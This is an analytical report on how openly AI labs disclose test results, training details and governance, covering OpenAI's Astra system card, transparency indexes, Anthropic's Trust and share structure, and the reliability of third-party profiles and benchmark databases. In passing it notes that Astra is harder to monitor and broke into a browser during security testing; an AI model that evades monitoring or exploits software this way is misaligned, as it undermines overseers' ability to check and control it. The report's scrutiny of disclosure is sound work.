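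The Astra card meets many of these. It gives the number of questions, describes the human experts behind several thresholds, and explains which results come from a version of the model without refusal training. It explains less about how OpenAI reached its conclusions. For three new tests of more advanced abilities, OpenAI set provisional thresholds with help from a survey of 14 outside experts. On one of them, a test of predicting which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, Astra scored 0.42 against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI doesn't state whether it chose these thresholds before or after it saw the scores, which STREAM requires for full credit. A lab that chooses a threshold after seeing the score can set it just above that score. The card also doesn't mention how long staff had to interpret the biology results, or whether anyone disputed them.

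STREAM lets a lab leave out dangerous details if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that body in the report. OpenAI partly did this by sharing its detailed bioweapon scenarios with "select trusted third parties", but the card doesn't identify them or include their verdict on the scenarios.

McCaslin and colleagues designed the standard to be practical. They consulted 23 experts, some from frontier AI companies, and dropped or adapted criteria that reviewers thought too sensitive. The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a report could earn full marks for a badly designed test if it gave enough detail for readers to see the flaws.

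### How companies compare

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of a project that began in 2023, provides a broader check. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each of which specifies what a company has to disclose. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources that go into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. One of these, for example, requires a company to disclose the five largest sources for each way it acquires data. The other indicators cover the model itself and what happens after its release.

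AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer submitted reports on their own practices. The researchers compiled the information for Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI, using AI agents to help with the search and reviewing each finding by hand. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. Some of that difference probably reflects effort, since a company can include facts in its submission that it had never thought to publish.

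The average score was just under 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the project's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. The researchers suspect that the big labs want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one.

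Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, how people use their models, and how those models affect the economy. They published many test results, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. The Astra card shows much the same pattern in 2026.

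The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 exaggerates how much companies cut back. Four of the 13 companies in the 2025 index were new, and all four scored below the average. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, and the published group averages imply about 30 for DeepSeek and Alibaba. Without the newcomers, the 2025 average would be about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop. Five companies from the 2024 index had also left, so comparing 58 with 49 is still imperfect.

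The researchers also changed the indicators, adding several on data acquisition and usage, which companies tend to say little about. That could easily explain the small falls at Amazon (2 points), Anthropic (5) and Google (6), but it is less convincing for OpenAI (14), Meta (29) and Mistral (37). Mistral's fall may also partly reflect its not submitting a report in 2025, since every company in the 2024 edition had submitted one. Separating these effects would require scoring both years' disclosures on the same indicators. Some companies did stop disclosing information they had previously published. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

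The scores measure how much a company disclosed, not whether the disclosures were true. A company that published a detailed but inaccurate account of its data could score higher than one that declined to give any. The scores are also from before October 2025, so they predate California's disclosure law. The law may not change future scores much, because the disclosures it requires for every new model don't include training data or computing power.

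### Reports on open-weight models

Developers that release their models' weights disclosed more on average in the index than those that don't, but their scores fell into two groups. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined what open-weight developers put in their technical reports. Of the 171 model designs in a widely used software library run by Hugging Face, 91 had a paper linked in the library's documentation, and 64 of those papers met the study's criteria. Türkoğlu drew 40 at random, in proportion to the number from each period between 2020 and 2026. The study excluded the 80 designs without a linked paper, so its results probably make open-weight developers as a whole look better than they are.

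Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each report independently and supplied a quotation for every answer. A script checked that the quotations were real, and a third model, Grok 4.7, settled disagreements. No human has checked the answers yet. The two models' answers mostly matched, except on whether a report described its training data fully enough for someone else to rebuild the mixture, so the count of 2 reports for that question is unreliable.

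In eight of the 40 reports, the lab reran all the rival models under the same test set-up. In 22, it copied at least some of the rivals' scores from elsewhere. Eight reports included a third-party evaluation, and four included more than one training run or gave the spread across runs. All four date from before 2024. Repeating a full training run is extremely expensive, but labs could easily state that a result comes from one run.

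Many of the 40 reports are too old to be good evidence of current practice. Türkoğlu's published data show that 12 are from 2025 and 2026. In four of those, the lab reran the tests on rival models, in five it copied their scores, and two had third-party evaluations. Reruns may be slightly more common in the recent reports than in the older ones, but 12 reports are too few to tell.

Copied scores may not be comparable, because the tests behind them may differ. In one stark case, Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 lists scores on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, of 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic discloses in a note under the table that each lab's scores come from different tasks, so the 15-point lead could reflect easier tasks. Without the note, readers would have no way of knowing that the tasks differed.

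Türkoğlu also counted 73 claims that a new feature of a model's design or training was an improvement. Only 19 came with a controlled test, which compared results with and without the feature while keeping the model's size and training data the same. Another 20 came with a comparison in which other things also changed, and 34 had no comparison. The untested features may still work, but a model's strong performance doesn't show that its new features caused it.

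### Why labs withhold information

Competition is the most obvious reason labs don't disclose how they build their models. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and safety when it declined to give the model's size, hardware, training compute, data or methods. Frontier labs still withhold most of these details. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed. A rival that knew which data mixture worked could skip many expensive experiments. Competition is a weaker reason to withhold simple totals. Twenty-nine of Türkoğlu's 40 reports give the amount of text used in the main stage of training and 12 give the computing power, although a developer that gives its model away has less to protect.

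Labs leave out other details for security reasons, including unpatched software flaws, detailed bioweapon scenarios and the inner workings of safeguards. This is the strongest of the reasons, since publishing such details could directly help an attacker. It sometimes applies only temporarily. For example, OpenAI will have much less reason to withhold the name of the browser that Astra broke into once the browser's makers have fixed the flaws and users have updated.

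Labs probably withhold some details about their training data because they fear lawsuits. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over books, and a full list of sources would help other rights holders see whether they had a claim. This motive is an inference, since labs have little reason to admit to it. The same fear could discourage labs from publishing bad safety results, though OpenAI did report that Astra is harder to monitor.

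These reasons do not explain some of the smaller gaps. OpenAI could say whether it set its biology thresholds in advance, and keep the old HealthBench scores visible beside the new ones, without helping a rival or an attacker. Labs write these reports quickly, and some omissions are probably oversights. Labs may leave out other details because including them would make a result look weaker. Türkoğlu points out that marking a claim as untested makes it less impressive.

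Labs are also more open about some omissions than others. In the Astra card, OpenAI says it is withholding the browser's name and explains why, but it doesn't mention that training details are missing. California's law reinforces this habit, because labs must describe their redactions but don't have to mention leaving out information the law doesn't require.

When labs don't disclose how much their training data overlaps with test questions, published scores become harder to trust than they do with any other omission. Secrecy is a poor excuse, because a lab could publish the share of a benchmark's questions that it found in its training data without naming any source.

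## What labs disclose about their leaders, staff and control

In 2023 Anthropic published a web page about its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can choose some of the company's directors, and it still linked to that page in 2026. On 22 November 2026, two days after the company finished selling shares to the public, the page still introduced the five original trustees and described the Trust's power to elect most of the board as still to come. It did not mention that the company's founders now held 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

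The page was presumably accurate in 2023. Labs have little reason to publish a false name or job title, since reporters and the person's colleagues would notice. Their pages about people are misleading mainly because they go out of date and don't say who can overrule whom.

### How the record differs between labs

How much an outsider can learn depends heavily on who owns the lab. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams belong to companies that have been publicly traded for years. xAI belongs to SpaceX, which went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic went public in November. OpenAI was expected to go public but had not yet done so when Fortune (2026) examined its structure in June.

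All five labs decide whom to show on their websites and whether to date the page. Listed companies must also name their directors and top executives in filings, but those filings cover the parent company. In 2025, for example, Alphabet did not count Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, among its executive officers. Readers can learn a lot about who controls Google, Meta or SpaceX, but the filings may not show who is in charge of safety at the company's AI lab.

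Some of the best public evidence about who controls OpenAI comes from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who negotiated with the company over its October 2025 restructuring and published the terms. Under those terms, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of the business, and a safety committee of the foundation's board can halt the release of a model. The terms are better evidence than a company web page because OpenAI can't rewrite them alone. They could still change, and one critic told Fortune that it wouldn't be surprising if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure got in the way of a share sale.

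### Arrivals and departures

On 9 July 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a notice that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had joined the Trust. The notice described his career at length and included a welcome from Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, says Bernanke joined in June. Both could be right, since a company can announce an appointment weeks after it takes effect.

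Notices are less consistent about who appointed a director, which matters a great deal at a company where different groups choose different directors. In its notice that Chris Liddell had joined the board, Anthropic did not say who had chosen him. A LessWrong user, loops (2026), inferred by elimination in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the Trust had. Anthropic was more forthcoming when the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, because his appointment gave the Trust's appointees four of the seven seats. The company announced that they "now make up a majority of the Board."

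The Trust's appointees lost their majority on the board in May 2026, when Jay Kreps, another appointee, resigned and announced it in a LinkedIn post. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. As loops explains, the chief executive, co-founder Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The seat was still empty on 7 October, so for more than four months the Trust's appointees could not outvote the other directors, although the Trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat. Two weeks later, the Fortune headline on Kahn (2026), *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, still described it as "the trust that controls its board".

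Only one of the original five trustees, Neil "Buddy" Shah, was on the list that Lichtenberg gave in October. That list also lacks Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose appointment Anthropic had announced after 2023, so a membership list compiled from appointment notices alone would be wrong.

The public tends to learn about departures of safety staff from the person leaving or from reporters. Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". Digital Market Reports covered his resignation and included OpenAI's reply that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down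 when necessary. Anyone who relies on OpenAI's safety reports has good reason to want to know why he left.

Former employees know things that outsiders don't, but they may have seen only part of the company, and those who leave happily seldom publish their reasons. Legal agreements can also deter criticism. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to promise not to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the requirement. A lack of public complaints from former staff before that date is therefore very weak evidence that they were satisfied.

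### What a stock-market listing changes

A private company can describe its leaders more or less as it likes, but a company that registers shares for sale to the US public must follow the Securities and Exchange Commission's rules. For each director and executive officer, it must give the person's age, position and work over the past five years. It must also disclose directorships at other public companies and certain legal troubles, such as criminal convictions, from the past ten years. The rules also cover close family relationships between these people, so Anthropic has to disclose that Dario and Daniela Amodei are siblings.

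Two less well-known requirements are especially useful for AI labs. A company must describe any arrangement with someone else under which a person became a director. That disclosure would have answered the question about Liddell. A company registering for the first time must also identify employees who aren't executives but who contribute significantly to the business, and the rule lists research scientists as an example. However, the company decides who qualifies, and the requirement generally ends once it has started filing regular reports.

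Listed companies have to disclose their total number of employees when that is material to understanding the business. No similar rule covers the number who work on safety, so a lab can leave that figure out or publish one based on its own definition of safety work.

If the registration statement contains a material error, investors can sue the company, every director, the executives who signed the document and the banks that sold the shares. All but the company can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, so many of them will have their own lawyers check the text. An undisclosed agreement about who picks the directors could well be material, though a wrong date in a biography probably would not be.

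After the listing, the company normally has four business days to report the resignation of a director or the departure of its chief executive, its president, its heads of finance, accounting and operations, or any other executive whose pay it had to disclose individually. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must describe the disagreement and file any letter the director wrote about it. It doesn't have to explain why an executive left.

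If Anthropic had been listed in May, it would have had to report Kreps's resignation itself. The rule would not have applied to Coxon or Robinson. It covers a researcher or the lead writer of safety reports only if they are also among the company's top executives, and the same is true of most heads of safety teams.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026. On the cover, the company calls its governance structure "novel". The structure is also complicated. It has five classes of shares, and public investors can buy only one.

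| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors the Trust doesn't choose |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |
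| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the directors who fill a majority of the board's seats |

Classes F and T each consist of a single share with no claim on the company's profits, so the founders' votes are separate from their financial stakes. The founders would keep their 50.1% of the vote if they gave away 80% of their stakes in Anthropic, as they have pledged to do, or if the company issued new shares.

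According to Lichtenberg, the founders cast all of their share's votes together if a majority of them agree. So if four founders supported an ordinary motion and every other shareholder opposed it, the motion would pass by 50.1% to 49.9%. If no majority of founders agrees, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the founders' jointly owned company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Until then, Anthropic says in the filing, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes.

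The Trust's power is different but also large. A board hires and dismisses the chief executive, so the directors whom the Trust elects could in principle replace Dario Amodei. The founders can't stop this by voting on those directors, because their share doesn't count in elections for the Trust's seats. According to the cover of the S-1, the Trust's directors make up a majority of the "authorized members" of the board, but a company can leave an authorised seat empty. The S-1's statement would have been true throughout the months when the Trust's appointees held only half of the filled seats.

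It is harder to tell who can overrule the Trust. On its 2023 page, Anthropic disclosed "failsafe" provisions that let large supermajorities of shareholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It did not say how large the supermajorities had to be or which shareholders would count. In October, loops read the company's certificate of incorporation, the legal document that sets out its shares, and found no such provisions, so they must be in the Trust's own agreement. Anthropic had published neither that agreement nor a separate voting agreement that might limit which directors the Trust can choose.

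Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. In June, Fortune had said that a supermajority of investors held this kind of power. If Mowshowitz is right, the people best placed to override the Trust now include those it is supposed to check. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as their special share lasts, with the Trust taking over only after enough of them leave. That is a prediction about how people will behave, and the Trust's right to choose most of the directors counts against it, but that right does not necessarily give the Trust control of the company.

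Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety one. The list of trustees supports this. Anthropic describes them in the S-1 as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The original five included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. In October there were four trustees and one empty seat. One trustee ran a health charity, one ran a national security think tank, one had chaired the Federal Reserve and one taught physics at Harvard. Any of them may know a lot about AI safety, but none became known for work on it.

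Anthropic's older web page and its S-1 describe the company three years apart, so they don't contradict each other. But a reader who found only the page would not learn about the founders' new power. Even before the filing, news reports were a better guide than the page. On 7 October, loops noted that the press had already reported a plan to give the founders special voting rights.

### From draft to listing

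The S-1 was also out of date within a week. Anthropic had left the share price and the number of shares blank, and the accounts stopped at the end of June. Anthropic warned on the cover that the information was "not complete and may be changed", that no regulator had "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", and that it is a crime to claim otherwise. Every company has to include warnings like these, so they don't suggest a problem with Anthropic's filing, but they are a good reason not to describe anything in an S-1 as confirmed by the government.

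Anthropic filed the first amendment to its October filing on 2 November. Rijo (2026) compared the two versions in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The amendment added results for July to September, when revenue rose to $17.0 billion but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter to a loss of $567 million. Its commitment to buy cloud computing from Google grew from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion. Anthropic also added an important warning that its models might "imminently" meet its own safety framework's definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. The governance structure stayed the same in substance.

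The details of the sale also kept changing. On 10 November, Anthropic (2026) proposed to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Eight days later, Anthropic (2026) reported that the offer had grown to 980 million shares at $83 and that the Commission had declared the registration statement effective, which allowed the sale to go ahead. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November under the symbol ANT. The sale closed the next day, and Anthropic (2026) reported a total of 1.127 billion shares, which included extra shares the banks had used their option to buy.

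Careful reporters can therefore give different sizes for the offering, depending on which share count they use. CBS News reported on the first day of trading that Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion, which matches 980 million shares at $83. The final 1.127 billion shares come to about $93.5 billion, of which roughly $2 billion went to selling shareholders. For most purposes, the final prospectus and any later filings are more useful than the better-known October draft.

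### What names and titles don't show

A name and a job title are easy to check against a filing, a news report or the person's own profile. Influence is much harder to check, and sometimes people inside the company misjudge it. Anyone accurately describing OpenAI's governance in the week before 17 November 2023 would have said that the board had the final say. On that day the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, as it was legally entitled to do. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

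Anthropic's Trust has never faced a public test like that. Its directors could vote to remove a founder, but the vote might be reversed if staff, investors and major customers all sided with the founder. The Trust could also have a lot of influence without using its formal powers, if executives avoid decisions they expect it to oppose. Readers can't tell from a list of trustees whether either is the case.

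Outsiders can partly check whether Anthropic's trustees are independent. Anthropic states that they hold no equity in the company, and it would be risky to tell investors that if it were false. But holding no equity doesn't prove they are independent. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Existing trustees now select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", according to its notice about Cuéllar, and outsiders can't tell how much the company's opinion affects the choice. Trustees also serve one-year terms, so a trustee who annoyed the others could lose their seat fairly soon.

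Nasdaq's test of director independence also has limits. It mainly covers ties such as recent employment, family relationships and large payments. Nasdaq normally requires most of a company's directors to pass, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one person or group has more than half of the votes for directors. Anthropic states in the S-1 that it is a controlled company. It can still choose to have a mostly independent board.

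Descriptions of a company's governance published outside the company can also come from people with ties to it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, was written by people who disclose that they were Anthropic's outside lawyers and helped design the Trust. Readers might mistake it for an academic assessment because it is on a university's website. The lawyers are well informed about how the Trust was meant to work, but they are not neutral judges of whether it works that way.

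The authority of safety staff is probably the hardest thing to judge from outside, even when a lab gives their names and titles correctly, as OpenAI did. In July 2023 it announced a team to work on controlling future AI systems much smarter than people, named the team's two leaders, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that it never got that much. Both leaders had already resigned, and one of them, Jan Leike, had written publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products.

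Readers would learn more from a title such as "head of safety" if the company also explained whether that person can stop a release, who can reverse the decision, and who can fire them. Past decisions would be even better evidence. If a safety lead had delayed a profitable model against the chief executive's wishes and kept the job, outsiders would have good reason to believe that person had authority. Labs have little incentive to disclose such disputes, and US securities rules don't generally require them to.

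## How third-party profiles differ from company pages

Outsiders who profile an AI lab have less reason than the lab to flatter its leaders and models, and they can report things it would rather not publicise. But they take much of their information from the lab itself, and often nobody tells them when that information changes.

### How compilers build and correct them

Volunteers write Wikipedia. Under its rules, they must rely on published sources, and people with a financial tie to a company should suggest changes on the article's discussion page instead of editing the article. Anyone else who notices an error can usually fix it in a minute. Wikidata, a sister project, stores facts as separate statements that programs can read. For example, a statement might record that a person sits on a company's board, with start and end dates. If nobody adds the end date, a former director looks like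 a current one.

Crunchbase and PitchBook sell information about private companies. Both use software to collect news and filings, and employ staff to check the results. They also accept information and corrections from the companies and investors they describe, so their profiles can be partly self-descriptions. People write their own LinkedIn profiles. The site offers optional checks of identity and current workplace, but it doesn't verify a whole career, and people who leave a job can take as long as they like to update their profiles.

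Some newsrooms publish organisation charts. The business-news site The Information has one for Anthropic that covers 64 people, including managers, directors and members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Reporters can include people whom the company doesn't list, but they have to recheck each entry when they revise the chart.

Machine-written reference sites are cheaper to produce. Longterm Wiki, which covers AI risk, splits its content into individual facts and has an AI model check each one against its source. Some of these checks are good. In March 2026 the wiki listed the appointment of Chris Liddell to Anthropic's board as an event in the Trust's history. The check rated this only partly supported, because the source didn't say whether the Trust or the stockholders had chosen Liddell. The company's notice left this out, and an outside writer later had to work it out by elimination.

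Another of the wiki's checks wrongly concluded that Anthropic's main company page does not discuss the Trust. A copy of that page from 24 June names all the trustees, so the program had probably received an older version or only part of the text. The wiki now carries a warning that nobody has actively maintained it since May 2026. Readers should take the warning seriously, because an unmaintained page can look as polished as a current one.

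### What studies have found

The best evidence on business databases comes from researchers who obtained the records of real investments and looked up the same deals there. In 2002 Steven Kaplan, Berk Sensoy and Per Strömberg compared the contracts for 143 venture-capital financings with the two main databases of the time, which had missed roughly 15% of the financing rounds. In 2020 Andre Retterath and Reiner Braun made the same kind of comparison for eight databases, using 339 rounds at 108 companies from 1999 to 2019. VentureSource, PitchBook and Crunchbase had the best coverage and were the most accurate on companies, founders and funding.

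These studies are well designed because they check databases against signed contracts, which are much better evidence than another database. But they are weaker evidence of how well the same databases track directors and executives. Boards change, so a correct record of one can be wrong the next day, whereas a correct record of a funding round stays correct. Funding data also arrive late. Crunchbase warns in its market reports that the delays are worst for the youngest companies and that its seed funding totals rise considerably after a quarter ends.

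The best-known test of Wikipedia's accuracy is from 2005, when *Nature* asked experts to compare 42 pairs of science articles from Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica* without telling them which was which. They found 162 errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in *Britannica*, or about four per article in Wikipedia and three in *Britannica*. That was a respectable result for a free encyclopedia, but it may not hold for other subjects, because science articles have many interested readers and change slowly.

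Company articles may be worse. Marcia DiStaso surveyed 1,284 public-relations professionals for a study published in 2012. Of those familiar with the article on their company or a recent client, 60% said it contained factual errors. Nobody checked these claims, and people paid to protect a company's image may count an unwelcome fact as an error. The survey is more useful on delays. Respondents who asked for a correction on the discussion page typically waited days for an answer, and 24% never got one.

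How quickly Wikipedia reflects a change seems to depend on how much news coverage the change gets. In a 2015 study, Besnik Fetahu and colleagues compared Wikipedia's editing history with 20 years of *New York Times* articles. The delay for news events was usually very short, but the delay before a person or organisation got an article varied enormously. Wikipedia would probably report a record-breaking share sale within hours and take longer to report a trustee's quiet departure.

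In a 2012 experiment, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock had 119 students write either a traditional résumé or a LinkedIn profile. The LinkedIn group lied less about work experience and responsibilities, but more about interests and hobbies. They probably lied less about work because former colleagues can see a public profile and could expose a false job title. The experiment didn't test whether people keep their profiles up to date.

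### Anthropic's board and Trust on 18 May 2026

The Information last updated its chart of Anthropic on 18 May 2026, so that is a convenient date for a comparison. The first step is to work out who held each post that day.

In its February notice about Liddell, Anthropic named the other directors as Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi, Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings. Vas Narasimhan joined later, bringing the board to seven. loops links to the LinkedIn post announcing Kreps's resignation. LinkedIn encodes the posting time in each post's ID, which dates this one to 22 May. Kreps may have resigned a few days before announcing it, but on 18 May the public had no reason to think the board had fewer than seven members.

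The Trust almost certainly had three members: Neil "Buddy" Shah, Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. The June copy of Anthropic's company page, *Making AI systems you can rely on*, lists these three names. Fontaine was appointed in June 2025 and Cuéllar in January 2026.

The table compares five sources with that membership. "Outdated" means the information was once correct. "Confusion of roles" means the source lists the right person in the wrong body.

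| Source and date | Board | Trust | Mismatch with 18 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, company page, 24 June | Six directors, without Kreps | Shah, Fontaine, Cuéllar | Only Kreps, who had left by June |
| Anthropic, appointment notices, February to July | Six in February; Narasimhan makes seven | Shah, Fontaine, Cuéllar; Bernanke joins them in July | None for May, but outdated since |
| The Information, chart, 18 May | All seven, with five trustees under the same heading | Matheny, Bahl, Shah, Christiano, Robinson | Outdated: four old names, two current ones missing. Confusion of roles: trustees under "Board of Directors" |
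| Wikipedia, November | Six directors, without Kreps | Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke, Stubbs | Only changes that happened after 18 May |
| Longterm Wiki, individual facts, spring | Liddell's appointment | Changes involving Christiano, Robinson, Fontaine and Cuéllar | Wrong: a note that the company page does not discuss the Trust |

Of the five trustees on The Information's chart, only Shah was still in post. An earlier company page, quoted in the LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, dates Jason Matheny's departure to December 2023 and Paul Christiano's to April 2024, so the chart still included them more than two years after they had left. By 24 June, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson were no longer on the company's list. They could have left in the five weeks after the chart's update, but it is much more likely that they were already gone.

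It is less clear whether the chart presents the trustees as directors. All five appear under the heading "Board of Directors", but each is labelled "Long-Term Benefit Trust", and the introduction mentions an independent oversight body separately. A careful reader would work out that they belong to a different body, but someone who counted the names under the heading, or copied them with a program, would conclude that Anthropic had twelve directors. The chart also has "(Chair)" after Shah's name. Shah chairs the Trust, while Daniela Amodei chairs the board, according to Anthropic's October stock-market filing.

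The same confusion can produce a false statement. EgoistAI's *Anthropic Adds Pharma Giant's CEO to Its Benefit Trust Board* says Narasimhan joined the Trust, but the Trust appointed him to the company's board. The article appears to be machine-written, since it opens with leftover drafting notes such as "Now I'll write the analysis piece." It correctly reports that the appointment gave directors chosen by the Trust a majority on the board, which makes the mistake easier to miss.

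The date at the top of a profile shows when someone last edited it, but some of the entries may be much older. Pasricha's *Anthropic*, the November 2025 version of the chart, put the company's workforce at more than 2,000. The May version put it at around 3,000 and included Liddell and Narasimhan, who had both joined the board in between. So someone at The Information had updated the chart, including the board section, but left the old trustees in place. Both versions have the same introductory sentence about 64 people, so either the compilers removed as many people as they added or they didn't update the count.

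Some disagreements don't fit any of these categories because the sources use a word differently. The chart's introduction mentions seven co-founders of Anthropic. Wikipedia's summary box names eight, though its account of the company's history gives seven. Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the eighth, Ben Mann, is not among the founders who share control of the company's special voting stock. Anthropic told The Next Web that it was still fair to call Mann a co-founder. A profile could reasonably give either number, as long as it didn't describe all eight as sharing control of the special voting stock.

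### When several sources are really one

In November, Wikipedia's lists of the members of Anthropic's board and the Trust matched the company's. The Wikipedia article cites Anthropic's company page as its source for both lists, so the match shows that an editor copied the names correctly but isn't further evidence that the names are right.

News reports can also repeat a company's own information. In its 9 July notice about Ben Bernanke, Anthropic named the other trustees as Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar. *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* (Stan, 2026) gave the same list that day. The report was sound and the list was correct, but a reader who found the names in both places would still have only one source for them. A third article based on either would not add another.

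Profiles that agree with a company page are much stronger evidence if their compilers checked the facts independently than if they copied the page. Suppose the page has a 5% chance of being wrong about some fact. If four profiles copy it, the chance of an error is still 5%. If four compilers had each found the fact out separately, with a 5% chance of error each, the chance that all four were wrong would be 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about six in a million, and the chance that they had all made the same mistake would be lower still. Real profiles are somewhere in between, since a good compiler sometimes catches an error in the source, but most lists of directors are probably much closer to copies.

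Copied mistakes and odd details are good evidence that a third-party profile drew on a company page. The Information's chart lists the same five trustees as Anthropic's 2023 page about the Trust, in the same order and with the same job descriptions. Both describe Robinson as "Interim CEO of Effective Ventures US", but Robinson became head of a different organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism, in early 2024. Two researchers working separately in 2026 would be very unlikely to choose the same outdated job title. The chart's compilers almost certainly took the list from that page, directly or through another source, and didn't check it again.

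Experienced reporters can also pick up old wording. In October 2026 Kahn wrote that the Trust could elect a growing share of the board "and eventually a majority". That matches the 2023 page, which the article links to. When the article came out, the Trust already had the right to fill four of the seven seats. The article is accurate and up to date about who the trustees were, so a reader can't judge one part of a profile by the quality of another.

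Sources can also all repeat the same misleading number. News reports and databases usually value a private start-up by multiplying the price of its newest shares by the total number of shares. In a study published in 2020, Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev examined the legal terms of 135 American companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They found that the newest shares often carried protections that the other shares lacked. After adjusting for these protections, they found that the reported valuations were 48% too high on average. Checking a second database wouldn't have revealed the error, because it would have used the same method.

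A reader has to trace two profiles back to their sources to find out whether they are independent. Confirmation is strongest when it comes from someone who learned the fact in a different way. For example, Kreps's own post is good evidence that Kreps resigned, and the June company page confirms it because neither depends on the other.

### Databases that mix labs' scores with outside tests

The same problem affects databases of AI models, where it is harder to see because each entry is only a number. Some database operators run their own tests, some collect the scores developers publish, and some do both.

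*How We Built This*, the methodology page for a 2026 study of self-reported scores called *Close, But How Close?*, describes the scores that came from three sources. Artificial Analysis supplied 5,031 scores from its own tests. LLM Stats supplied 2,315 that it had gathered from developers' papers and announcements. Epoch AI, a respected independent research group, supplied 353, of which 176 came from outside evaluations and 177, about half, came from the developers themselves.

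The page illustrates its method with MiMo-V2-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Xiaomi reported a score of 83.7%, which the page credits to "Developer paper / LLM Stats". Artificial Analysis measured 83.5%. The three sources nearly agree, but they provide only two measurements because LLM Stats took its number from Xiaomi.

An exact match with the launch post is therefore a sign that a database may have copied the score. Suppose a reader initially thinks the database is equally likely to have copied the score or measured it. A fresh test would seldom match to the tenth of a percentage point, so assume it does so one time in 20. After an exact match, the chance that the score was copied is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05), or about 95%. The one in 20 is a guess, but the chance stays above 80% even if the true figure is one in five.

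Combining databases can also introduce new errors. Each source has its own names for models and benchmarks, so the researchers used an AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, to decide which names referred to the same thing. When it was less than 85% confident about a match, they asked it three more times and accepted the match only if all three answers agreed. This is a sensible precaution, though the model could make the same mistake three times. The researchers acknowledge that relying on a single model could introduce systematic bias, and their own audit found 27 problems with the method. Only 15 benchmarks had enough scores from both developers and outsiders to compare, so readers can't check the developers' numbers against anyone else's for most benchmarks in these databases.

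Some databases separate developers' own scores from outside evidence. LLM Stats' *Benchmaxxed AI Models*, a page about coding ability, lists 193 models with scores from their developers, 89 with outside evidence, and 49 with enough of both to compare. About three-quarters of the models with developer scores therefore have too little outside evidence to check those scores.

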